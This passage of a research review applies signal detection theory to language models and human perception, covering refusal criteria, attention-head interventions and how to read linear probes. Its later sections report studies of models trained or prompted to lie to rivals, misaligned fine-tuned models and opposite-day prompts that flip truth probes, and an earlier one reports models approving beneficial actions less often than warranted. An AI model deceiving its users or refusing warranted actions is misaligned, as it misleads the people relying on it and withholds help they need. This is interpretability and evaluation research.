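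The labels in this study are fairly noisy. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of the final labels agreed with 72. The analysis also counts a request for clarification as a failure to refuse, so a prompt that leads a model to ask questions instead of refusing makes it look more permissive. Still, these errors probably would not produce the same difference between refusing and answering prompts in every model.

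*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to act. On When2Call, which tests decisions about whether to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time.

To compare criteria between models, Dong and colleagues wrote questions about everyday objects and gave each one a score for how much an action would help. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room, because it brings the room two steps closer to normal, and −2 in a dangerously wet one. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

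P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(score − τ)])

The slope, a, is the sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model is as likely to answer yes as no. Of the 21 models with a well-estimated τ, 18 had a positive value, meaning they approved of an action less often than the scores warranted.

Some of this caution was only a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" favours acting. A preference for "No" of size b raises τ by b in the original wording and lowers it by b in the reversed one. If a model's τ is +4 in the original wording and −3 in the reversed one, its real threshold for acting is half their sum, 0.5, and its preference for "No" is half their difference, 3.5. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had a preference of 3 to 4 and a real threshold close to zero. The other 12 were still cautious after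 the correction. A question such as "Is the bird a parrot?" needs the same control, because a model that tends to answer "Yes" whatever the question will seem to expect parrots.

The signs of the τ values are more reliable than their exact sizes. The models' answers depended on whether an action would help but hardly on how much, so the share of yes answers formed a step rather than a smooth curve. In nine of the 21 models, that share never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation.

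Dong and colleagues also deliberately shifted the criterion. They steered the models with a vector taken from the models' own activations, then trained four of them to imitate their steered versions. The training shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, and a random vector of the same length did not have this effect. This is better evidence that sensitivity and the criterion can vary separately than a comparison of different models, which may differ in many other ways.

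### Temperature changes both measures

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The model divides every logit by the temperature before converting the logits into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more probable. This seems to change only the criterion, since the logits stay the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea with 8,000 factual questions, three models and seven temperatures, or 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

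From the lowest temperature to the highest, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the criterion moved from about −2.9 to −1.4. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Models write different answers at higher temperatures, so the items Cacioli scored changed with the temperature. In experiments on people, by contrast, the stimulus stays the same when the experimenter changes the rewards.

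If we read the log-odds of two fixed answer words, as Laubrock did, temperature changes neither the order of the scores nor which of them are above zero, because it divides every score by the same positive number. Temperature can still affect the results of experiments that ask a model to write out its answer and then grade the text.

### Unequal variances and saturated answers

Cacioli also found that the equal-variance assumption was false in every condition. If we plot z(H) against z(FA) at many thresholds, the slope of the line is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution, so it should be 1 if the variances are equal. Cacioli's slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A typical slope in studies of human recognition memory is about 0.8.

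A slope below 1 can make a pure criterion shift look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for eagles, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for parrots. With the threshold at 0, z(H) is 1 and z(FA) is 0, which gives a d' of 1. With the threshold at 2, z(H) is 0 and z(FA) is −2, which gives a d' of 2. The observer seems to have become twice as sensitive, but only the threshold has moved. The measure d_a corrects for the slope, s:

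d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s · z(FA)]

In this example it is 1.26 at either threshold. It also equals √2 · z(AUC), so it is better to compute sensitivity from graded scores when they are available. Gupta and Tanwisuth had only refusals, and they report a slightly higher d' for prompts that emphasise answering (2.46) than for prompts that ask for evidence (2.25). The largest criterion difference between any of their prompt types is 0.25. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would create a difference of about 0.13 in d', so at least part of this small effect may be an artefact.

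Saturated answers, in which a model says the same thing to nearly every input, cause a different problem. Because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to each total. If a model answers "human" to all 239 AI messages and all 61 human messages in Laubrock's chat collection, the corrected rates of answering "AI" are 0.5/240 and 0.5/62. The answers contain no information about which messages are AI, but the resulting d' is about −0.5 because the correction affects the two rates differently when the groups are not the same size.

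Laubrock avoids this by computing d' from the log-odds. In one experiment, models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus both answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0. Only the log-odds show that OLMo 2 tended to rank true statements above false ones (d' = 0.80), while Apertus tended to do the reverse (d' = −0.88). Correcting the threshold would therefore have helped OLMo 2 but not Apertus.

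Even with graded scores, the criterion cannot move much once every answer is the same, and d' has a ceiling that depends on the number of items. With 100 pairs of statements, Laubrock's method cannot give a d' above 3.64. If two prompts both reach the ceiling, we cannot tell whether they differ.

### A perceptual shift can look like a response bias

The most serious objection is that a change in the criterion, c, may not reflect a change in decision. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), point out that many researchers treat a change in d' as perceptual and a change in c as decisional. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails and shorter with inward-pointing ones, to show that the inference from c is invalid.

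In their example, an observer sorts lines of 5 and 7 cm into short and long. Perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observer calls a line long if it looks longer than 6 cm. When the lines have no tails, the observer calls 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones long. Since z(H) is (7 − 6)/1.2, or 0.83, and z(FA) is −0.83, d' is 1.67 and c is 0.

Suppose that outward tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer. Their average perceived lengths become 5.8 and 7.8 cm, z(H) rises to 1.5 and z(FA) to −0.17. The hit rate is 93%, the false-alarm rate is 43%, d' is still 1.67 and c is −0.67. Suppose instead that the tails don't change how the lines look, but the observer starts calling lines long at 5.2 cm. The hit rate, false-alarm rate, d' and c are the same as in the first case, because they depend only on the difference between perceived length and threshold.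 We therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however much data we collect from this task.

The equivalence holds only if the shift is the same for both kinds of stimulus. If the tails lengthened each line by 13%, the gap between the averages would grow from 2 to 2.26 cm and d' would rise to 1.88. But a cue in a prompt could easily cause a uniform shift. If the word "parrot" adds the same parrot-like component to the activations for every bird, it changes the model's representations, yet the answers will show only a change in the criterion, just as they would if the prior affected only the answer.

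The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion researchers reach. When people see one flash while hearing two beeps, they often report two flashes. Some researchers concluded that this was a perceptual effect because d' was lower with two beeps than with none. Witt and colleagues used the published accuracies to calculate d' and the criterion for one beep. Compared with that baseline, d' hardly differed (0.73 against 0.83) but the criterion differed greatly, which by the usual reasoning would make the illusion a response bias.

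Witt and colleagues allow one exception, for detection tasks in which the other trials contain nothing at all. A perceptual effect can then shift only the signal distribution, so it changes d' and c measures the decision. Labelling short lines "absent" would not meet this condition, because the effect could still make those lines look longer. The exception is of little use for language models, because they also produce activations for a blank picture, and a cue may shift those too. Even in people, an expectation might cause them to see something on an empty trial.

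*Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli* concerns a display in which two objects move towards each other and can seem either to pass through each other or to bounce. People report a bounce more often when a sound plays at the moment the objects meet. In one experiment, participants had to detect a weak tone while they watched the display. They mostly reported a bounce when they thought they had heard the tone, whether or not it had been there, and mostly reported no bounce when they missed it. This shows that people could report a bounce more often even without a sound. The result fits an effect on the decision, but believing that there was a tone might also have changed how the movement looked.

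Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, separated the two more convincingly. Participants saw a line and then either judged whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line or adjusted another line to match the length they had seen. They learned which task they would do only after the line had disappeared. In different parts of the experiment, the lines had Müller-Lyer arrowheads, one length was more common than the other, or one kind of mistake carried a larger penalty.

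All three manipulations changed the judgments substantially, with effect sizes of 0.67 for the illusion, 0.79 for the base rate and 1.08 for the costs. Only the illusion changed the lengths people reproduced, with an effect size of 1.29. The effects of the base rate and the costs on reproduced length were 0.15 and −0.12, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect in both cases.

A general distortion of perceived length could not explain why the base rate changed people's judgments. If expecting long lines made every line look longer, the reference line would have looked longer too. The line that participants adjusted would also have looked longer, so the effect would have cancelled out in their adjustments (the concern behind the El Greco fallacy). The result is still good evidence that a base rate can change what people decide without changing how long a line looks to them, at least for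 simple lines and explicit odds.

Other ways to identify a perceptual shift are less reliable. *Defending subjective inflation* (2020) discusses the idea that a perceptual bias should persist even when people learn after every trial whether they were right. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in people who know about it, but a stubborn habit of giving a particular answer might persist too. Response times are another clue. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that base rates and costs biased fast responses more than slow ones, while the illusion biased both about equally. But they concluded that a model of response times could not by itself identify a perceptual bias. A language model that answers with one word doesn't provide this clue at all, because it passes every input through the same layers.

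An equivalent of the reproduction task is harder to find for a model. We could ask it to describe the bird instead of naming it, but a cue that favours the word "parrot" may also favour "bright green feathers", whatever the model has represented. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) argues that signal detection theory locates the criterion only relative to the internal responses, so separating the two explanations requires a direct measure of the internal state. Researchers can record all of a model's activations, which gives them an advantage over those who study people, provided they can tell which changes matter.

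## Attention: separating what is relevant from what is probable

A cue can change a model's activations because it makes something probable or because it makes something relevant. Summerfield and Egner (2009), in *Expectation (and attention) in visual cognition*, use this difference to define expectation and attention. Expectation helps people use what is probable to interpret ambiguous input. For example, a box-shaped blur is probably a breadbox in a kitchen and a mailbox on a street. Attention selects what is relevant, even when it is unlikely. Someone who has lost a ring on a beach attends to every glint in the sand, though each one is unlikely to be the ring. They also expect to see the sea, but have no need to look at it.

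Attention and expectation are easy to confuse because both help people detect things faster and more reliably. Summerfield and Egner list four ways prior information could do this: it could give one answer a head start before the stimulus appears, strengthen the signal before the brain's internal noise is added, amplify signal and noise together, or reduce the evidence needed for an answer. Only strengthening the signal before the noise is added should raise sensitivity (d'). The others produce more false alarms along with more hits, which indicates a shifted criterion (c).

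A single cue often indicates both what is relevant and what is probable. In the psychologist Michael Posner's classic task, people press a button when they see a light, and an arrow points to the side of the screen where the light will probably appear. The arrow also shows where the useful information will be. Rungratsameetaweemana and Serences (2019), in *Dissociating the impact of attention and expectation on early sensory processing*, point out that psychologists first took faster and more accurate responses to lights on the cued side as evidence of better sensory processing there. Later researchers could often explain these responses by a greater willingness to report a light on that side.

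### Varying relevance and probability independently

*Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes* (Yon, Zainzinger and colleagues, 2020) used separate cues for relevance and probability. Participants tapped with their index or middle finger while they watched a hand on a screen. On half the trials, one of the hand's fingers moved for 17 milliseconds. Participants then had to say whether a particular finger had moved. People have spent their lives seeing their index finger move when they move it, so they should expect the hand on the screen to match their own, even though matching movements were no more common than others in the experiment.

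In the first experiment, participants were more willing to report a matching movement and slightly better at detecting one, with a d' of 1.42 against 1.28. But people usually need to watch the finger they are moving, so a matching finger may have seemed more relevant as well as more likely to move. Yon and colleagues therefore added an arrow in two further experiments. The question concerned the finger the arrow pointed to two times out of three, but the arrow did not predict which finger would move.

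Participants were still more willing to report matching movements, but matching no longer reliably affected d'. The arrow did affect d', which in the last experiment was about 1.14 for the finger the arrow pointed to and 0.91 for the other one. The separation was not perfect, because the arrow also made participants more willing to say that the finger had moved. The early advantage in d' was also small enough that it may have been due to chance rather than attention. Yon and colleagues also argue from response times that the expectation biased the sensory evidence itself. This claim is less secure than the criterion shift, since Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that a model of response times could not by itself identify a perceptual bias.

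Sengupta and Sridharan (2025), in *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making*, used money instead. Their 24 participants watched two striped patches, one on each side of the screen. The patches vanished for a fifth of a second, and each had a 50% chance of coming back with a different tilt. Participants learned which patch to judge only after the patches came back.

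In one session, the reward for a correct answer was fixed on one side, while on the other it switched between larger and smaller than that amount every 10 to 16 trials. When the variable side had the larger reward, d' was 0.43 higher on that side and 0.60 lower on the fixed side than when it had the smaller one. The criterion hardly changed. In the other session, the two sides had equal rewards overall, but on the variable side the reward for a correct "yes" was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the reward for a correct "no". This shifted the criterion on that side and had no reliable effect on d'. Brain responses and small eye movements associated with attention changed only when rewards differed between the sides.

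A reward for saying "yes" is not an expectation, and the probability of a change was always 50%. But it should affect the criterion in the same way. If a correct "yes" earns V(yes), a correct "no" earns V(no) and errors earn nothing, the observer who earns most answers "yes" whenever

d' · x + ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln[V(yes) / V(no)] > 0

where x is the evidence and p is the probability of a change. Doubling the reward for "yes" therefore moves the best criterion exactly as far as doubling the odds of a change. The experiment shows that researchers can alter the priority of a place and the bias towards an answer independently. It does not tell us what a change in probability would do to d'.

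An experimenter could do the equivalent in a prompt by putting two sentences before a picture of a man with a hat and a bird. One sentence would state whether the question is likely to be about the hat or the bird. The other would state either that nine out of ten birds in the collection are parrots or that nine out of ten are eagles. By testing all four combinations, the experimenter could measure how each sentence affects d' and c while the other stays the same.

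### Exceptions to the usual pattern

Many studies of people find that relevance changes sensitivity and probability changes the criterion. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, for example, people lowered their criterion by 0.21 when told that a faint touch was likely, whether they were told before each block or before each trial. Some apparent exceptions may come from cues that indicated both what was probable and what was relevant. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* discusses a study in which people were better at locating an object when they knew whether to expect a car or a cat. Because they knew the category, they also knew which features to look for.

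Rungratsameetaweemana and Serences think this problem affects even most experiments designed to avoid it. In their own experiment, targets were red or blue and horizontal or vertical, and each of the four combinations had its own button. When most targets in a block were red, people could expect red without knowing which button to press. They responded faster and more accurately, but the expectation did not change two electrical brain signals, one linked to early sensory processing and one to the build-up of evidence. Both signals did change when the targets were clearer.

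Other exceptions are harder to explain. In four listening experiments in *Organizational principles of multidimensional predictions in human auditory attention*, predictable sounds raised sensitivity (d') whether the task required attention to pitch or to timing. *Faster But Less Precise* found that expectation made people respond faster but reproduce what they had seen less precisely, and that task relevance did not alter the loss of precision. Practice may also matter. In *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure*, 12 people completed an average of 5,750 trials each, and the cues came to bias their sensory responses as they gained experience.

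Attention can also shift the criterion. Banerjee, Grover and colleagues (*Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*, 2019) used an arrow to indicate which of four patches was most likely to change. Sensitivity was highest at the cued patch and about equal at the other three, while the bias towards reporting a change at each patch varied with the probability of a change there. The two effects were uncorrelated across participants. Because the arrow indicated both which patch was relevant and where a change was likely, some of the bias may be due to expectation.

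Relevance and probability can interact even when an experiment varies them independently. In *Attentional gain is modulated by probabilistic feature expectations*, Marzecová, Schettino and colleagues (2018) showed people striped patches and told them which side of the screen to attend to. One tilt was three times as common as the other, but people were asked only about the width of the stripes. One early brain response reflected attention and expectation separately. Attention increased another response only when the patch had the common tilt. *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli* found that expectation had no effect on visual cortex when a competing task drew attention away from the stimuli. A change in d' is therefore some evidence that a cue worked through relevance, but it cannot replace a design that varies relevance and probability separately.

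The distinction between attention and expectation also depends partly on how attention is defined. *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes* reports that expected movements were easier to decode from visual brain areas, and that in most of these areas this was true regardless of what the task made relevant. It adds that the two cannot be separated if the effects of irrelevant probabilities count as attention.

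### Attention weights are not selective attention

A transformer's attention weights determine which positions a head reads from, but not what information it passes on. Selective attention depends on how strongly relevant information influences later processing, whatever the mechanism.

Suppose an attention head at the answer position gives the bird a weight of 0.2, and the bird's value vector has a component of 3 in the direction that favours "eagle" over "parrot". The bird then contributes 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, in that direction. An instruction to concentrate on the bird could raise this to 1.2 by doubling the weight, or by making an earlier layer double the component to 6. Selective attention therefore does not require a change in the weight. A change in the weight is also not sufficient, because raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 adds nothing that would help to identify the bird if the component is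 zero.

Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so an expectation set by an earlier word must also act through them. If the word "parrot" comes before a picture of a bird, a head at the bird's position can read from the word and add parrot-related content. If the word were "eagle", the same head could add eagle-related content with the same attention weight. Finding that a cue works through attention heads is therefore not evidence that it works through selective attention.

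### Blocking and freezing attention

Intervening on attention heads can narrow down how a cue works. Suppose a prompt contains a cue, then a picture, then a question. The experimenter needs a neutral prompt of the same length, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The effect to explain is the difference in log-odds between the two runs.

To block the route from cue to input, the experimenter stops the picture's positions from attending to the cue's positions in every layer, just as a causal mask stops attention to later positions. The question and answer positions can still attend to the cue. Any words between the cue and the picture could pass on the cue's information, so the experimenter blocks the picture's attention to those words too. The remaining attention weights still sum to 1, so other positions gain influence. Blocking an equal number of unrelated words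 shows how large this effect is.

If the cue still affects the answer, it did not need to alter the picture's positions to do so. It may have biased the answer directly or changed what the later positions read from the picture. If the effect disappears, it depended on the picture's positions. This rules out a bias that comes directly from the cue, but the answer position might still be using parrot-related content at the bird's position as evidence for "parrot".

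Freezing the weights separates changes in where a head reads from changes in what it reads. For one head at the answer position, let A and v be the weights and values in the neutral run, and ΔA and Δv the changes that the cue produces. The change in the head's output, before its final linear transformation, is then

Δr = Σⱼ A(j) · Δv(j) + Σⱼ ΔA(j) · v(j) + Σⱼ ΔA(j) · Δv(j)

If the experimenter runs the cued prompt but replaces this head's attention weights with those from the neutral run, only the first term remains. If the cue still affects the answer when this is done for all heads, changes in the weights are not needed to produce that effect. The cue can still affect how the model represents the picture, because a head at the bird's position gives the cue's position the same weight it gave the neutral word there, but the information it copies from there now comes from "parrot".

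The reverse test keeps the neutral run's values and inserts the attention weights from the cued run, which leaves only the second term for a single head. If this moves the answer towards "parrot", changing where the model attends is enough to shift the answer, which would support the idea that the model represented the eagle but made little use of it. If neither test reproduces the effect, the effect may require both changes at once, which is the third term. A failure is less informative than a success, because mixing two runs can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce.

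None of these tests can separate the effect of relevance from that of probability. A model might read more from the bird's beak because the question is about beaks, or because it expects a parrot and parrots are easy to recognise by their beaks. To separate the two, the experimenter has to combine the interventions with prompts that vary relevance and probability independently.

### How a question marks the relevant object

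Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a question changes how a model represents a picture that follows it. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, mostly with simple images of coloured shapes. The questions asked how many shapes had some property, whether any shape had it, or which shape was above, below or beside another.

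For each task and layer, they trained a linear probe on the activations at an object's positions to predict whether the question was about that object. Accuracy started near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they removed the question, or replaced it with a description of all the objects in the image or of three objects that weren't in it, newly trained probes stayed at chance in every layer.

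The control prompts show that the signal came from the text, since the images alone did not give the labels away. They are less informative about which aspect of the text mattered, because none of them mentioned one object in the picture and left out the others. In the counting and yes-no tasks, the signal might therefore only mean that an object matches a word in the question. The spatial task is better evidence that the signal reflects relevance. "What shapes are above the green square?" names the square but neither of the other two shapes, and the probe could still identify which of those two the question was about, so the model must have worked out which object was relevant.

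To test whether the mark affects answers, Song and colleagues ran each image with two questions that differed only in which object they were about. They averaged the difference in an object's activations between the two questions to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to an irrelevant object should make the model treat it as relevant, and subtracting it should do the opposite. For example, if the model is asked how many green shapes are in an image that has one, adding the vector to a blue cross should make it answer two.

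Steering changed about 60% of the correct answers in the counting task and nearly all of them in the other two. Random vectors of the same length did worse. At high strengths, they sometimes worked when damaging the representation was enough to change the answer, as in changing a count from one to zero, so Song and colleagues kept all vectors below the strength at which random ones began to succeed. Vectors from one task mostly worked in the others, though those from the spatial task did not work for counting. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs. The mark is therefore fairly general, and it affects the model's answers.

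The questions also changed how strongly the models represented colours and shapes. Song and colleagues built a vector for each colour and shape from images without any text, then measured how far each object's activations pointed along it. When a prompt said to focus on shape or colour, the model mainly strengthened its representation of the object's own shape or colour. In images of two overlapping shapes, asking about the one in front strengthened the representation of that shape's colour and form, although the question named neither. This effect appeared several layers after the mark, which suggests that the model first finds the relevant object and then emphasises its features.

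They tested whether the later change matters by freezing the relevant object's activations from a chosen layer onwards. This weakened the model's preference for that object's colour or shape over the other object's, whichever layer they started from. But freezing stops all further processing at those positions, not just the amplification, and it doesn't hold the attention weights fixed. The result shows that continued processing of the object contributes to the answer, but it is weaker evidence that amplifying the object's features does.

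These experiments are good evidence of a top-down effect, where a goal stated in the text changes how the model represents the picture. They do not show that an expectation would do the same, because the prompts changed which object or feature mattered and gave no information about how common anything was. The control measurements suggest how to look for the difference. In the overlapping images, the measurements for colours and shapes absent from the picture stayed near zero, as they should if relevance amplifies what is already there. A statement that most shapes in the collection are red might instead strengthen red in the representation of a blue square. If it strengthened red only for red shapes, the effect would look more like relevance. If it changed the representation of neither, it might still affect the answer.

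### Telling a model what to think about

A model can also represent a concept because the prompt tells it to think about that concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), Claude models were told to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey compared the activations on the sentence with a vector for the word. Every model tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when models were told not to think about the word, its representation was slightly above the baseline for unrelated words. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase produced a much smaller difference or none.

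Lindsey suggests a simpler explanation for this than deliberate control over internal states. Some attention heads probably read from earlier words fairly indiscriminately, so they carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later position. The instruction to think about it might tag the word or the coming sentence as worth attending to, which would make those heads carry more. Replications in 14 open models, from 0.27 to 235 billion parameters, found the same difference and no clear trend with size. Since even very small models show it, a simple tag seems more likely than anything resembling reflection, although nobody has yet traced the heads responsible.

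Such a tag would be a case of relevance, but the instruction may also make the word more probable as the next word. In a replication with Gemma 3 27B, the concept was strongest on words like "the" and "of", which it could plausibly follow. When told to think about a word while copying a sentence, the model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 28% of attempts, usually because it inserted the word. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, by contrast, the word's representation fell back to baseline by the final layer, so it had little effect on what those models wrote.

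Under either explanation, the model represents the concept in addition to the sentence. A model that represents aquariums while writing about a vase still represents the vase as a vase.

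## Probes: what a changed reading can mean

Suppose a probe trained to tell parrots from eagles gives the pirate's eagle a higher parrot score when the prompt has mentioned parrots. The model might now represent the bird as more parrot-like, but the score could also rise for other reasons. The activations might only carry a trace of the word "parrot" alongside an unchanged representation of the eagle. The probe's direction might correspond to a different property in the new prompt. Or the probe might have been responding all along to a surface feature of the prompt, such as its format.

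### The parts of an activation

Let h(x, c) be the activation at the bird's position when the picture is x and the cue is c. We can write it as

h(x, c) = m(x) + u(c) + r(x, c)

Here m(x) is the activation for the same picture after a neutral cue, and u(c) is the average change that the cue produces across all the pictures in the experiment. The interaction, r(x, c), is the remaining part of the change, which depends on the picture. We can split any set of activations this way because these are definitions, not a theory of how the model works. If the cue changes the activations by the same amount for every picture, r(x, c) is zero and u(c) is added cue content.

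A linear probe multiplies the activation by a weight vector w and adds a constant b, so its score splits into the same parts:

w·h + b = w·m(x) + w·u(c) + w·r(x, c) + b

Suppose eagles score 1 on average after a neutral cue and parrots score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the researcher counts any bird above 2 as a parrot. The parrot cue could then change the scores in either of these ways:

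| | Eagles | Parrots | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral cue | 1 | 3 | 2 | 84% |
| Added cue content | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 65% |
| Better separation | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 93% |

With added cue content, w·u(c) is 1.5 and the interaction contributes nothing. The eagles' and parrots' scores are as far apart as before, but 69% of the eagles are now above the threshold. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at representing birds. With better separation, the average score stays at 2, and the interaction lowers the eagles' scores by 0.5 and raises the parrots' scores by 0.5.

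The last row assumes that the scores for each kind of bird are no more spread out than before. If the cue stretched all the scores by half, the averages would also become 0.5 and 3.5, but the standard deviation would grow to 1.5 and d' would still be 2. Using the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, avoids both mistakes.

The value of u(c) depends on which pictures the researcher averages over. If the cue raises parrots' scores by 2 and leaves eagles' scores unchanged, the average change is 1, which makes it look as though the cue raised every bird's score. If a blank picture's score rises as much as the birds' scores, the shift doesn't depend on there being a bird. Pictures of unrelated objects, such as hats, test the same thing while giving the model something to represent. An irrelevant cue of the same length, such as a sentence about teapots, shows whether any extra sentence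 would have the same effect.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used several of these checks. They told Llama 3.3 70B to play one of 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and used a probe to score false statements for truth. The character would have believed some of the statements, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and rejected others on the same topics. The chat format shifts all of a probe's scores, so they compared the two groups instead of relying on the raw scores.

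For all 15 characters, the instruction to play the character lowered the probe's scores less for statements the character believes than for statements it rejects. Added cue content cannot explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups equally. A second version of the experiment evoked each character with a list of biographical facts instead. Neither neutral facts of the same length nor facts shuffled between characters reproduced the effect. But the effect was small compared with the change in the model's answers. The model identified itself as the character every time it was asked, while the probe still mostly separated true statements from false ones.

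### Does a uniform shift change the representation of the bird?

There is a good case that the cue doesn't change how the model represents the bird. The scores for eagles and parrots still differ by as much as before, and anyone who knew the cue could subtract its contribution to recover the original scores. Prior log-odds are also an added term, so a model could record at the bird's position that parrots are common without misrepresenting the bird.

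On the other hand, later layers receive only the sum. If they read the activation along the probe's direction, they cannot distinguish an eagle with added parrot content from a bird that looked slightly more like a parrot to begin with. A uniform shift can still be a change in how things look, as in Witt and colleagues' example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which makes every line look longer by the same amount.

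The disagreement is partly about what a representation of the bird is. If it is the information that the activations carry about the bird, a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. If it is what the rest of the model treats the bird as, the shift may change it. The blank picture helps to decide which description fits better. If a cue shifts the scores of eagles and parrots equally but leaves blanks and hats alone, it has changed how the model represents birds, much as the tails in the Müller-Lyer illusion make lines look longer but do nothing to an empty page. If the cue shifts every score, it is more natural to say that the model retains information about the cue.

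That memory might still cause a wrong answer if later layers use it as evidence about the picture. A second probe, trained to detect whether the prompt mentioned parrots, can show whether the activations contain enough information to distinguish the cue from the bird, but not whether the model uses that information.

### A probe for truth that is also a probe for something else

A probe's labels may fit more than one property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained on those conversations gets the same labels for either property. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for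 the prescribed answer must add up to 1, and a very low score for the truth is also a very high score for the prescribed answer.

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, while a probe trained on allies and rivals together had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The bit was therefore still there, although the first result alone could suggest that the model had inverted the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Since the prompt stated the bit outright, the second probe may only have found a copy of that statement.

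An important control is to test a probe under a cue that was absent from its training. If a probe trained after a neutral cue separates the birds equally well after the parrot cue, the direction it learned still works. If it fails but a new probe trained after the parrot cue succeeds, the information has survived in a different direction. If both fail, the separation may have weakened, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect.

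Training a new probe for every prompt can cause its own problem, though. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various prompts instructing it to deceive rivals. For one prompt, a probe trained on that prompt's conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained once on a reference prompt had an AUC of 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on allies. Since both probes read the same activations, the difference came from how they were trained.

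The truth direction can also change when the model is trained further. Sturgeon and colleagues examined models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth direction after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the one before. They therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model but kept the original probe when they changed only the prompt.

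### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a probe's reading can reverse within a single conversation. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and had Gemma 3 27B process each one once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". They trained a probe on the activations at the reply to distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones. For each question, they subtracted the wrong reply's probe score from the right reply's, then added up the differences to get a margin. Anything the conversation adds equally to both scores cancels out, so cue content added this way cannot by itself make the margin negative.

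The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. The prompt also contained two examples, in one of which the model says that the Earth is larger than the sun. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe's margin in favor of true replies shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples, so false replies scored higher. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

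As in Jayabahu's game, the probe may never have measured truth, because in an ordinary prompt the true reply is also the one the model is supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, with labels that followed the truth in both. Fitting those labels required a direction that separates true from false replies in both kinds of prompt, even though the model's behaviour reverses between them.

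The researchers tested it on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model explains the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. They inserted Gemma's side of both conversations instead of having Gemma write it. For general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same, and the model still answered 95% correctly after either conversation. For questions about the conversation's topic, the margin became negative, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on chakras.

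The stable readings on the general questions are an important control, because they would have reversed too if the conversations had broken the probe or reversed the truth direction for everything. The effect appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably identify true replies, and not only in the last few layers, where the model prepares its answer. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

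Having unusual claims in the prompt was not enough by itself. In two further tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about it. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed it more, but much less than the conversation about consciousness had. The stories differed from the conversations in several ways, including their format and who made the claims, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most.

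### Playing a role or changing a belief

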